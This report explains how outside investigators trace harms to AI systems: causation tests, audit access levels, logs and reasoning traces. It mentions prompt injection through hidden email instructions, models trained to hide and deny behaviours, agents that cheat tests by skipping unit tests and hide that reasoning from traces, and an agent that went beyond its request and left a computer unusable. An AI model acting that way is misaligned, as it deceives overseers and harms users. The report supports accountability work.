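# What outsiders need to know to find out how an AI system caused harm

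## What it means to trace a harm to an AI system

AI incident investigation means finding out, after someone has been harmed, whether an AI system contributed to the harm and why it happened. Investigators borrow methods from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and medicine, and take their idea of a cause mostly from the law. Much of the difficulty is practical, because the companies that built and ran the system usually hold the necessary records, while the people investigating are outsiders such as an injured person, a court, a regulator or a reporter.

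An invented case will help explain the terms. An electrician, fourteen months into a new job, applies online to a bank for a $15,000 loan. The bank refuses her four minutes later.

### The parts of a system and who knows about them

The bank's system has several parts. The central part is a model, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers (its weights) are set by training on data. This one is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Before each application, the model reads a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to assess credit and recommend approval or refusal. A retrieval store holds the bank's lending policies, and software searches it and adds the relevant pages to what the model reads. Tools connect the model to outside systems, and one of them fetches the applicant's record from a credit bureau. Filters check what goes in and what comes out. The user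 interface is the screen where a loan officer or the applicant sees the result. Ordinary code, which engineers call scaffolding, connects these parts.

The fault behind a harm can lie in the system prompt or the software around a model, though people often call the whole assembly "the AI" and look for the fault in the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) includes examples. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email containing hidden instructions. On the public evidence, the software around the model caught neither the instructions going in nor the data going out.

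Knowledge of the parts is divided among several parties. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains a model or builds the AI system around it, has the weights, the training data, the internal test results and much of the code. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, in this case the bank, which chose the policies in the retrieval store and knows what it did with the recommendation. A user is anyone who operates the system, perhaps a loan officer. Users have some information that nobody else does, such as the settings on their own machines. The electrician is an affected party, meaning a person harmed by an AI system, whether or not she ever used it. An investigator is any outsider trying to find out why the harm happened.

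Developers, deployers and affected people each lack some of the information needed to trace a harm. According to NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, a deployer may not know whether the training data resemble its own customers, and a developer may not know how customers are using the product. Affected people may not know that an AI system is involved.

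### What counts as an incident

A common starting point is the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. As Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set it out, an incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

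- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- damage to property, communities or the environment

The OECD calls an event a hazard if such harm could plausibly follow but has not. EchoLeak, which researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed, looks more like a hazard under this definition, though Ezell and colleagues treat it as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that some require harm to have happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes alleged harms and near misses.

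The OECD definition includes harm caused "directly or indirectly," so an event can qualify even if nothing malfunctioned and nobody was at fault. The reporting form that Perset and colleagues propose lists these possible links between system and harm: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. A reporter may tick several. Calling an event an incident is therefore a reason to investigate it, but establishes little about the cause or who was at fault. The electrician's refusal would qualify most clearly if the bank had broken a law that protects her rights, such as a ban on discrimination in lending. A clerical mistake would fit less clearly, although the form does list economic harm.

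### But-for causes and contributing causes

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) explains that liability requires the defendant to be a "but-for" cause of the injury, meaning that the victim would not have suffered the same harm without the defendant's act. According to the paper, this is hard to show because many companies and components are behind an AI system. The but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test in Anglo-American tort and criminal law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. It appeals to people because they care whether an act made a difference.

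The investigator has to state what "but for the AI system" means in each case. It might mean the same bank with a human loan officer, or with last year's scoring formula, and the electrician's chances differ between the two. It can also be hard to prove what would have happened otherwise. In the encyclopedia's example, a crewman drowns after someone has destroyed the tug's life preserver, and it is hard to prove that anyone would have thought to throw it, in time and far enough, had it been on board. With software, investigators can occasionally test the alternative instead of guessing. Anthropic, an AI company, edited the transcript of an unintended attack by one of its models to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. The model still attacked, which is evidence against blaming the attack solely on the model mistaking the setting for a simulation.

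A contributing cause is one of several factors that together produced the harm. Many contributing causes also pass the but-for test. In an attack like EchoLeak, data leaks only if the hidden instructions are present and the filter is missing. Other cases are less clear, such as the update OpenAI released in April 2025 that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company could offer only a hypothesis, which Ezell and colleagues quote, that several changes may together have caused the problem, though each had looked beneficial by itself.

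Tracing a harm is hard when either of two faults would have been enough to cause it. Suppose the retrieval store gave the model an old policy against lending to anyone with less than two years in their job, which the bank had dropped in the spring. Suppose the credit bureau tool also gave the model a record of a default by another woman of the same name.

| What the investigator corrects | Result when the application runs again |
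|---|---|
| Nothing | Refusal |
| The old policy only | Refusal, because of the default |
| The credit record only | Refusal, because of the old policy |
| Both | Approval |

Correcting either fault alone would not have changed the refusal, so on a strict but-for test neither fault caused it. Lawyers illustrate this problem with two fires that join and burn down a house, when either would have burned it down alone. The law rejects the conclusion that neither fire was a cause, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The best-known fix is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A factor counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were together enough for the harm and would not have been enough without it. One such set is the old policy and her fourteen months in the job, and another is the stray default and the bank's rule against lending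 to defaulters. Both faults therefore count as causes, which is surely right.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents and robots, grade each factor's causal role numerically. To grade a factor, they find a smallest set of factors that includes it and whose change would have averted the outcome. They add any other factors that must be held fixed for the change to work, then divide one by the total number of factors. A but-for cause scores 1. The two faults in the bank's system score 1/2 each, and if there were a third fault that was also sufficient on its own, all three would score 1/3. These grades are not shares of blame and need not add up to 1. For example, two faults that were both necessary would each score 1.

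Researchers who study AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, have adopted a similar but-for test. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a definition in which the decisive error is the earliest step whose correction alone would have changed the outcome. In the electrician's case, no single correction would have changed the outcome, so a method that must always name one step will name the wrong one or, at best, only half of the cause.

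The cause can also depend on the order in which the software checks its inputs. If it checks the credit record first and stops when it finds a default, the old policy never reaches the model. The default then caused the refusal, even though the policy would have caused it if there had been no default. An investigator can establish which one was the cause only from a record of what the model read and in what order.

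### Three questions

Tracing a harm to an AI system means asking whether the system took part at all, why it behaved as it did, and whether someone should have foreseen or prevented the harm. People tend to treat these as one question and then ask for the wrong records.

Outsiders may have no way of checking whether an AI system was involved. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reported that the model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, so this was internal work at the developer and no public product was at fault. Anthropic told the police on October 7, eighty-one days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false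 homicide tip"* (2026). The electrician is in a similar position if her refusal letter does not mention software. To find out whether an AI system was involved, she needs the bank's own record of how it reached the decision, including the systems it used and the name of anyone who reviewed the result.

That record will not explain why the system recommended refusal. To find out, the investigator needs the text that went into the model, including the policy page and the credit record, and the text that came out. The investigator also needs the versions of the model and system prompt in use that day and, if the level of access allows it, a chance to run the application again with something changed. If the policy and the credit record are both in order, the cause may lie in the model's training, and the investigator needs a different set of documents. Even a thorough inquiry can end without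 an answer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, gives the example of the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test vehicle in Arizona in 2018, where the detailed investigation that followed may not be enough to show whether the cause lay in human oversight, the programming of the sensors or wider flaws of the system.

Whether people could have foreseen or prevented a harm depends on what they knew and when they knew it. Suppose another customer had complained six months earlier about a mix-up between namesakes, or the minutes of a meeting show that the bank put off clearing out its old policies. These documents would bear heavily on blame, but they wouldn't help to reconstruct the refusal. The law makes a similar distinction between cause in fact and "proximate" or legal cause, which is considered second. Under one well-known version of the test for proximate cause, the defendant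 must have been able to foresee the harm at the time of acting, so a warning is of little use without a date.

A person can also break a rule without affecting the outcome. Du and Chen's method accounts for this by reporting duty, breach, causation and harm separately, as negligence law does. If the bank's rules require an officer to read every refusal and nobody read the electrician's, that is a breach. But if officers let 99 in 100 refusals stand when they do read them, reading hers might well have changed nothing. The evidence for that is in other applicants' files.

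Suppose a developer never built an alert for doubtful credit matches, and the officer who would have received it would not have opened it. Either failure was enough to let the harm through. If two people set fires that were each enough to cause the damage, both are liable. But when two parties each fail to act, Anglo-American courts mostly hold neither liable, even if both had a duty to act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A case can therefore depend on whether the records show that a company did something or failed to do something.

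### One refusal or thousands

Some harms are visible only across many cases. Suppose the bank's system approves 62 per cent of men and 51 per cent of women with the same incomes and debts. Each refused woman's file may contain a plausible reason, so an investigator needs the outcomes of thousands of applicants to find the gap. The gap still does not prove that a particular woman would otherwise have got her loan. Lawyers and statisticians treat that problem as one of probability of causation.

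Sidhu and colleagues separate the analysis of one incident from the analysis of many together, which depends on people recording the incidents in comparable terms. They leave open whether a recurring failure, or a model that harms many people a little, counts as one incident or thousands. This matters where a duty to report depends on severity, because small losses may each fall below the threshold if they are counted separately.

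### Investigations, audits and explanations

An audit before release tests for anticipated failures under controlled conditions. Sidhu and colleagues point out that deployment also brings emergent behaviour, attacks and unplanned uses. An investigation works backwards from a harm that has already happened, so it is primarily about the event and only secondarily about the model. The bank's system could have passed an honest audit in March, when its retrieval store held the right policies, and still wronged the electrician in June.

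An explanation to the person affected covers even less. Under the OECD's AI principles, which the NTIA quotes, people adversely affected by a system should get enough plain information about the factors and logic behind the outcome to challenge it. The bank might tell the electrician that it refused her because of a default on her credit record. This is true and she can act on it, but when she has the default removed and applies again, the bank turns her down under the old policy.

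To get further than that, an investigator needs six kinds of record:

- **Activity logs** hold the inputs, outputs, actions and times of a particular use, sometimes with the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer.
- **Version records and change logs** identify the model, system prompt, settings and retrieved documents in use at the time, and what the developer or deployer had recently altered.
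- **Build records** cover the training data, the feedback and the objectives that shaped the model's behaviour.
- **Test results and warnings**, including complaints, show what the developer or deployer knew and on what date.
- **Design and release documents** set out what the system was for and why people chose to build and release it in that form.
- **Data about other people** show whether the system treated one person badly or a great many.

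## Telling possible causes apart, and how far each level of access reaches

A record can help an investigator choose between two possible causes only if its contents would differ depending on the cause. In the electrician's case, suppose the two candidates are the old lending policy and the other woman's default. Her refusal letter would read the same either way, so it can't help. The log of what the model read can help, because it will contain an out-of-date policy page if the policy was to blame, and the other woman's default if the mix-up was.

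An investigator needs a piece of information only if its contents would differ depending on which possible cause is the real one. Investigators can test this before requesting a record by writing down what they would expect it to contain under each cause. If the expected contents are the same, the record is not worth fighting for. Whether a record is useful also depends on the question being investigated. The log that separates the two causes of the refusal, for example, would look the same whether or not anyone had warned the bank about namesakes.

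Collecting more of the same evidence doesn't solve this problem. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, gives a short proof. A detector scores a model's responses to a set of tests. If two mechanisms give identical responses, they get identical scores, so neither a better detector nor more runs of those tests will tell them apart. The investigator has to run a different kind of test or look inside the model, and even that may fail. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), internal data can separate two hypotheses if they involve systematically different computations, but the paper does not claim that current tools can give firm guarantees.

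### A list of possible causes

To use the test, an investigator needs a list of possible causes. Ezell and colleagues offer one for AI agents, based on methods that aviation and other industries use to trace accidents from an individual's error back to the organisation behind it.

Their list has three parts. System factors are design and development choices that stay the same from one use to the next: the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors belong to a particular use, and include the task as the user worded it, the tools, and the information that reached the agent. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent did given these factors. For example, an assistant adding Stripe payments to a website might overlook an existing route in the code, misunderstand what a subscription is, build its own card form when Stripe supplies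 a safer one, or make a sound plan and then leave out the error handling. The term "cognitive" doesn't imply a human-like mind, since it covers only observable flaws in the agent's outputs and behaviour.

Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm, but they arise from the system and its context. Investigators who conclude only that "the model misunderstood the request" have not explained why it did.

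Ezell and colleagues then match each kind of information to the factors it can reveal:

| Information | Factors it can reveal |
|---|---|
| System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documents, change logs, code and other artefacts | System |
| User prompts, outside information such as web pages, and details of the tools | Contextual |
| Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, timestamps and identifiers | All three |
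| Version and settings, and access to the model itself | All three, mainly by letting investigators reconstruct the event |

The table is a good checklist, but reading each row on its own is misleading. It links user prompts only to contextual factors. Investigators also need the prompts to tell whether an agent overlooked an instruction, because they have to compare the instruction with what the agent did. The version and settings identify what ran, but they don't establish its causal effect, as *OOM-RL II* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in systems that keep changing, points out.

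Public incident databases contain little of this information because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the vehicle misidentified a stop sign. A database without those details could record both as collisions with the same technical cause.

### What the public record of EchoLeak leaves open

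EchoLeak, the weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how far an investigator can get with public documents. The advisories establish one contextual factor, which is that Copilot could read an inbox containing an email with hidden instructions. They also establish one system factor, which is that the scaffolding didn't block those instructions or stop data from leaving.

Ezell and colleagues also find several questions that outsiders cannot answer from the advisories. The design of the scaffolding is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Copilot had no suitable filter or had one that failed. They know little about what an email had to contain for the attack to work. They also don't know whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own request, or distinguished them and followed them anyway.

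Both possible model errors would produce the same leak, so reproducing it would not show which one occurred, but their reasoning traces would differ. In a trace of the first error, the model would treat the email's text as something the user wanted. In a trace of the second, it would identify the text as coming from a stranger and then act on it. A developer might fix the first error by marking more clearly where each piece of text came from, but that would do little about the second. An investigator would need component logs to see whether a filter ran and passed the email or no filter ran at all. Ezell and colleagues also ask for the change logs of Copilot's defences and of the patch, because without them nobody outside Microsoft can judge whether the repair dealt with the cause.

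### Four levels of access

Investigators and auditors sort their access to AI systems into levels. Black-box access lets them see or test only a system's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds logs, prompts and settings, but not the model's weights or training data. White-box access includes the weights and internal computations, and forensic writers usually include the training data too. Outside-the-box access covers the documents, code, data and internal test results surrounding a model. It can come with any of the other levels or by itself, so a lawyer might have every internal test report without ever querying the model.

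"Grey-box" has two meanings, which can cause trouble in a contract or a court order. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for the logs, prompts, retrieval stores and tool records of a deployed system. The second meaning is more useful for tracing a harm, because word probabilities would not show the electrician's investigator which policy page the model read.

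Accounts of who has which level of access also vary. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) assigns white-box access to the developer's own teams, grey-box access to trusted outside auditors, one or the other to regulators, and only black-box access to independent researchers and users. Dehghantanha and Homayoun put the regulator in the black-box group. Both can be right, because a regulator with strong legal powers may still start out with nothing except the complaint. The electrician has even less, because she has only one output and can test the system only by applying for another loan.

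Some proposals for routine audits tie the auditor's confidence to the level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines several levels of assurance. Its "moderate" level requires at least months of work with grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews, while "high" requires white-box access over several years and the authority to examine any area of concern. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also pairs each level of model access with a level of information, and calls grey-box access with "substantial" information the state of the art.

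### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone are not enough to audit an AI system, though voluntary outside audits of the leading systems mainly relied on them at the time. They disagreed with Google, which had told the European Union in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. They argued that there are too many possible inputs to try and that the choice of queries biases the result. Models asked to explain their decisions also tend not to give their actual reasoning. The most important limitation for tracing a harm is that queries can't separate a model from the filters around it. A tester who sends emails to Copilot can see whether data comes out but has to guess which component let it out.

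Black-box testing can miss rare faults because there are too many possible inputs to try. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 10,000 inputs like those a tester sends. The chance that 5,000 independent tests all miss it is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61 per cent. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives general bounds of this type. When the number of tests multiplied by the frequency of inputs that trigger the fault is small, black-box testing leaves a substantial error in the estimate of risk, even if the tester adapts each query to earlier answers. Under the paper's assumptions, probing the model's internals avoids this limit.

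Black-box methods have done better in experiments. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many openings for the target to continue as raw text, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse than the best black-box tools, and one of them reduced success to 22.3 per cent. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. On those models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.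 An ordinary chat window doesn't let users submit raw text for the model to continue, so a member of the public is closer to the 35.5 per cent result.

Stronger AI investigators can do better on simpler models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could only send inputs and read predictions, but its prompt told it which three kinds of problem to look for. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems, and 60 per cent of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check failed a test they had fixed in advance. Most of the failures were real features of the model that were too small to pass, but 15 per cent of the 1,089 reports described something the researchers could not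 find in the model.

An earlier experiment by the same pair, Liu and Yang (2026), *Computation, not weight access*, compared the levels on small networks. Black-box access worked as well as white-box access, as long as the AI investigator could run calculations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) offers some evidence that deeper access helps. It reports that retraining a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. An auditor can't retrain a model through queries alone, but the paper leaves the comparison with other methods to future work.

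All these experiments were about finding a behaviour that nobody had noticed. An investigator usually starts with the harmful output, and often with the input that produced it, so rare triggers matter less. The investigator still has to explain the behaviour. One of Liu and Yang's networks was trained on simulated hospital data that recorded too few deaths among women farmers over 65, to imitate cases where families take patients home to die. GPT-6 Astra found this group in all six runs. But the network would give the same low predictions if those women really did die less often. Its weights would not show which explanation was right either, because they encode whatever the data contained. An investigator would have to find out how the hospitals recorded deaths.

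The 2024 argument is therefore weaker than it was about finding faults, at least in small models and for investigators with good tools, but it still holds for explaining them.

### Three investigations of one financial adviser

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with an invented case. A financial advisory firm deploys an AI assistant built by another company. The assistant has a system prompt, a retrieval store, the customers' interaction history and a tool that carries out transactions, subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction.

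They name five possible causes. The test for needed information shows which records would count for or against each of them:

| Possible cause | What an investigator should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data, meaning corrupt examples in the model's later training | Examples that favour the product, and steering that continues without the retrieval entry |
| Corrupted retrieval entry | The entry in the text that the model read, and steering that stops when the firm removes it |
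| Prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in a message or document | The instructions in the logs, before the steering begins |
| Model update | Steering that begins on the date of the update |
| Weak controls on the transaction tool | A transaction that passed the checks, or never went through them |

The three parties that investigate can collect different evidence, so their findings carry different levels of confidence. Some evidence disappears so fast that even the developer may miss it.

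| Investigator | What it can collect | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (white-box) | Weights, fine-tuning data and training settings, as well as deployment records | Poisoned fine-tuning examples led to the steering | High |
| Firm (grey-box) | Logs, prompts, customer history, retrieval store, tool calls and policy-check records | The retrieval entry alone does not reproduce the steering, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
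| Regulator (black-box) | Reported outputs, and whatever the firm hands over | The harmful behaviour is systematic, from an unknown cause | Low |

The developer reaches its finding through training-data attribution, a family of methods for linking a behaviour to particular training examples. The firm can rule out causes but cannot inspect the model. The regulator has to study a surrogate, a second model built to imitate the system's answers, and by then the developer has updated the original. If a surrogate reproduces the steering, that doesn't show whether the fault lay in the model or in what the model read, because the surrogate would reproduce it in either case.

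The pattern is convincing, but the ratings come from Dehghantanha and Homayoun's judgement, not measurement. They say that nobody has evaluated their method on a set of real investigations, and that the developer's techniques give indications of a cause, not automatic proof. The firm's finding about the policy checks rules out only a malfunction. The configuration itself may have been too lax, and the unauthorised transaction still needs an explanation.

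The ratings also don't account for who is investigating. In this story the developer incriminates itself, which makes its finding easier to believe. If it had used the same methods to clear its own training data, the regulator could not have checked the result, and a rating of "high confidence" would have been too high.

### How much a finding should change the odds

A calculation shows how much one finding is worth. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an investigator considers poisoned training data and a corrupted retrieval entry equally likely, so the odds between them are 1 to 1. The firm deletes the entry, and the steering continues. If the training data were poisoned, the probability of this result would be 0.9. If the entry were to blame, it would be only 0.1, allowing for a copy that survived elsewhere in the store. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the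 second, and it multiplies the odds:

new odds = (1 to 1) × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 9 to 1

Poisoned training data is now nine times as likely as a corrupted entry. If the steering had stopped, the odds would have been 9 to 1 in favor of a corrupted entry.

If the regulator's surrogate would show steering with probability 0.95 under either cause, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, and the odds stay even. A hundred more queries with a ratio of 1 would not change them. In these terms, an investigator needs a piece of information if at least one of the things it might contain has a likelihood ratio other than 1. The further the ratio is from 1, the more effort it is worth making to get the information.

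Odds of 9 to 1 mean a probability of 90 per cent only if there are no other possible causes. Suppose there is a third, a hidden instruction in the customers' interaction history, and all three were equally likely at the start. Suppose also that if the hidden instruction were the cause, the steering would continue after the deletion with probability 0.9. If the steering does continue, poisoned data and the hidden instruction each have a probability of 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 47 per cent, and the retrieval entry has about 5 per cent. The deletion therefore shows that the retrieval entry is an unlikely cause, but it doesn't help tell the other two apart.

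Repeating the test also has limits, because a surviving copy of the entry would spoil every run in the same way. The firm therefore can't multiply the odds by nine each time it deletes the same entry. But it could replace the guess of 0.1 with a measurement by planting corrupted entries in a clean test system, deleting them, and counting how often the steering continues.

### Irrelevant evidence in plausible reports

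More access also gives an investigator more material to misuse. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested whether an AI auditor would rely on internal evidence from the wrong case. The auditor, a small language model, had to interpret passages of AI law and policy and cite evidence for its findings. Yoo paired each of 60 passages with ten packages of evidence, producing 600 reports. Some packages held notes on the passage. Others held readings from inside a second small model that had processed the passage, such as labels for its internal activity patterns. In one condition, Yoo replaced the internal readings with those from a different passage without telling the auditor.

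Human reviewers scored the reports from four of the conditions from 1 to 5. A high score is good in every column except misuse.

| Evidence in the package | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Notes and internal readings | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
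| Internal readings from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor cited the wrong-case readings almost as often as the right ones, with 9.65 citations per report compared with 10.13. The reviewers gave 39 of the 60 wrong-case reports at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, meaning the reports were largely right about the passage but cited unrelated evidence. Only 3 of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

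The study's design partly explains this, because every package included the passage and the auditor could answer from it without the internal readings. An incident investigator has no such passage. Both models were small, and Yoo did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. Still, a reader who checked only whether the conclusions sounded right would have accepted most of those 39 reports.

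Investigators can apply Yoo's control by giving the analyst, human or AI, internal evidence from an unrelated incident in place of the real evidence and checking whether the conclusion changes. If it stays the same, the conclusion didn't depend on the original evidence.

### Harms with several causes

Many harms have no single root cause, so an investigator who tries to choose between two possible causes may blame one when both contributed. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues report in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) that failures can arise from interactions among a system's layers and components, and Vadlamani and colleagues attribute some failures to how engineers joined the subsystems. OpenAI's hypothesis about the flattering GPT-4o update also involved a combination of causes. Yet a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked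 companies for "a root cause analysis" of serious incidents, and Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not explained how to do one.

Which cause is called the root cause hardly matters for preventing the next incident. Sidhu and colleagues describe analysing a single incident as a search for technical, organisational and contextual factors together, with prevention as the main goal. Anyone who can change one of these factors can do so before the others have been assessed. For example, a developer can improve the filter that screens incoming text while a deployer blocks the agent from websites known to carry malicious instructions.

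Blame is harder to divide, but the test still works if "both together" goes on the list of suspects. In the financial adviser's case, somebody could run the assistant with and without the corrupted entry, using both the poisoned model and a clean one:

| When the steering appears | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| With the poisoned model only, whether or not the entry is there | The poisoned data was enough by itself |
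| With the entry only, whichever model is running | The entry was enough by itself |
| Only with the poisoned model and the entry together | Each needed the other |
| With either one | Each was enough by itself |

Each additional possible cause doubles the number of combinations to test. Five causes, each present or absent, make 32 combinations, and the investigator has to run each one several times because the model's answers vary. In practice, investigators would use the logs to rule out most of the causes and run experiments only on the last two or three.

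Access is the bigger obstacle, because the experiment needs both the firm's retrieval store and a version of the developer's model without the poisoned examples. Neither company has both, and the regulator initially has no access to either.

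## Records of what the system did: conversations, actions and reasoning traces

Investigators usually ask for the activity log first, because they need to know what a system did before they can work out why. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers log the inputs and outputs of each component as well as those of the model. If the bank in the electrician's case had a second model checking the first one's recommendations, that second model would need its own log.

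### The fields of a log

| Field | Question it answers | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | What did the user ask for? | The difference between a bad request and a bad response |
| Full text the model read, including the system prompt and stored memories | What could have influenced the answer? | Hidden instructions, and the means to run the event again |
| Retrieved documents | Which pages did the search supply? | The difference between a wrong page and a page the model misread |
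| Tool calls and their results | What did the system do, and what came back? | The difference between a model's mistake and a tool's failure |
| Outputs, before and after filtering | What did the model write, and what did the user see? | Whether other software changed or blocked the answer |
| Filter decisions | Which checks ran, and with what result? | The difference between a missing filter and one that failed |
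| Reasoning trace | What did the model write on the way to its answer? | Clues to how it used its inputs |
| Times and identifiers | In what order did things happen, and in which session? | The sequence of events, and a way to match one record to another |

Tool results are easy to overlook. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that looks up each customer's past orders before giving advice. The order system limits the number of requests, so the agent sometimes gets nothing back and gives generic advice instead. A customer who has only the advice would probably blame the model, but the log would contain the failed request.

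Records of an agent's actions matter most when nobody is watching it work. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent to connect to another computer on the same network, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent connected, changed that computer's system and left it unusable. An investigator could see the harm from the broken computer, but would need the list of commands, with their times, to establish at which step the agent went beyond the request.

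Even a full record of what passed through the model can miss things that happened in the tools. Screenshots from an agent's browser may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask for the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart before, during and after the agent used it. They also want to know whose credentials the agent logged in with.

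Without identifiers, the other fields may be impossible to find. When users report a problem to OpenAI, they can include the conversation's identifier so that the company can locate the matching logs, which it can't do from a screenshot alone.

### What the user's copy leaves out

A person who talks to a chatbot is better off than the electrician, because they can see the messages and replies on the screen. That conversation may be enough to answer simple questions, such as whether the chatbot gave a particular piece of advice, but it is not the full log.

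The user's copy of a conversation is a poor basis for explaining the system's advice. It usually lacks the system prompt and any flags that safety software raised, and often lacks the reasoning trace. It may also lack the stored memories that the software added to the model's input. In papers filed with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lawyers for several people suing OpenAI over deaths and delusions allege that ChatGPT's persistent memory "stockpiled intimate personal details" and helped to make users dependent. An investigator can't test that allegation from the visible chat. If a reply in July draws on something the user wrote in May, someone reading the July chat can't see where the information came from.

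Users can fill some gaps in the developer's log, such as which permissions they gave an agent, which cookies their browser accepts and which software libraries they had installed. A complete account of an agent's mistake on someone's own computer may therefore need both the developer's log and information from the user.

### How far to trust a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace sometimes explains why a system acted as it did, but it can read like an explanation even when it isn't one. In OpenAI experiments that Baker and colleagues published in 2025, and that Ezell and colleagues cite, an agent's trace contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping unit tests, the small checks programmers use to see whether code works. An investigator with only the finished code would have had to infer the plan from its effects.

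But a model's written reasoning is not always the reasoning that produced its answer, as Turpin and colleagues found in 2023, before developers had begun training models to reason at length. In the 2025 experiments, when researchers penalised a model during training for reasoning about reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), the model could learn to leave such reasoning out of its trace while still misbehaving.

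A damaging statement in a trace is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one. For example, one open question about EchoLeak is whether Copilot's model mistook the hidden commands for the user's own, or identified them as a stranger's and followed them anyway. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely to begin with. The first two rows of this table are invented, and the other two follow from them.

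| | Ordinary training | Training that penalised such statements |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the trace calls the commands a stranger's, if the model did identify them | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of the same statement if the model did not | 2% | 2% |
| Odds that the model identified them, after a trace with the statement | 30 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Probability that the model identified them, after a trace without it | 29% | 48% |

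In the second column, a clean trace lowers the probability only from 50 per cent to 48. So before counting a clean trace in a developer's favour, an investigator needs to know whether the developer trained the model on what its traces contained.

An investigator who can run the system again can also check a trace against the model's behaviour. Suppose that, according to the trace, the electrician was refused because of the default on her credit record. Removing only the default would not change the result, because the old lending policy would still lead to a refusal, and a careless investigator would conclude that the trace was false. It is better to replace the old policy with the current one first and then remove the default. If removing the default then turns the refusal into an approval, the default did matter in the way the trace described.

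That test can support what a trace contains, but investigators need a different one to find what is missing. They change something that doesn't appear in the trace, such as the applicant's postcode, and run the application many times with each version. If the refusal rate changes, the postcode was an influence on the decision that is missing from the trace. Choosing what to change is hard because the trace contains no clue.

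### How long the logs last

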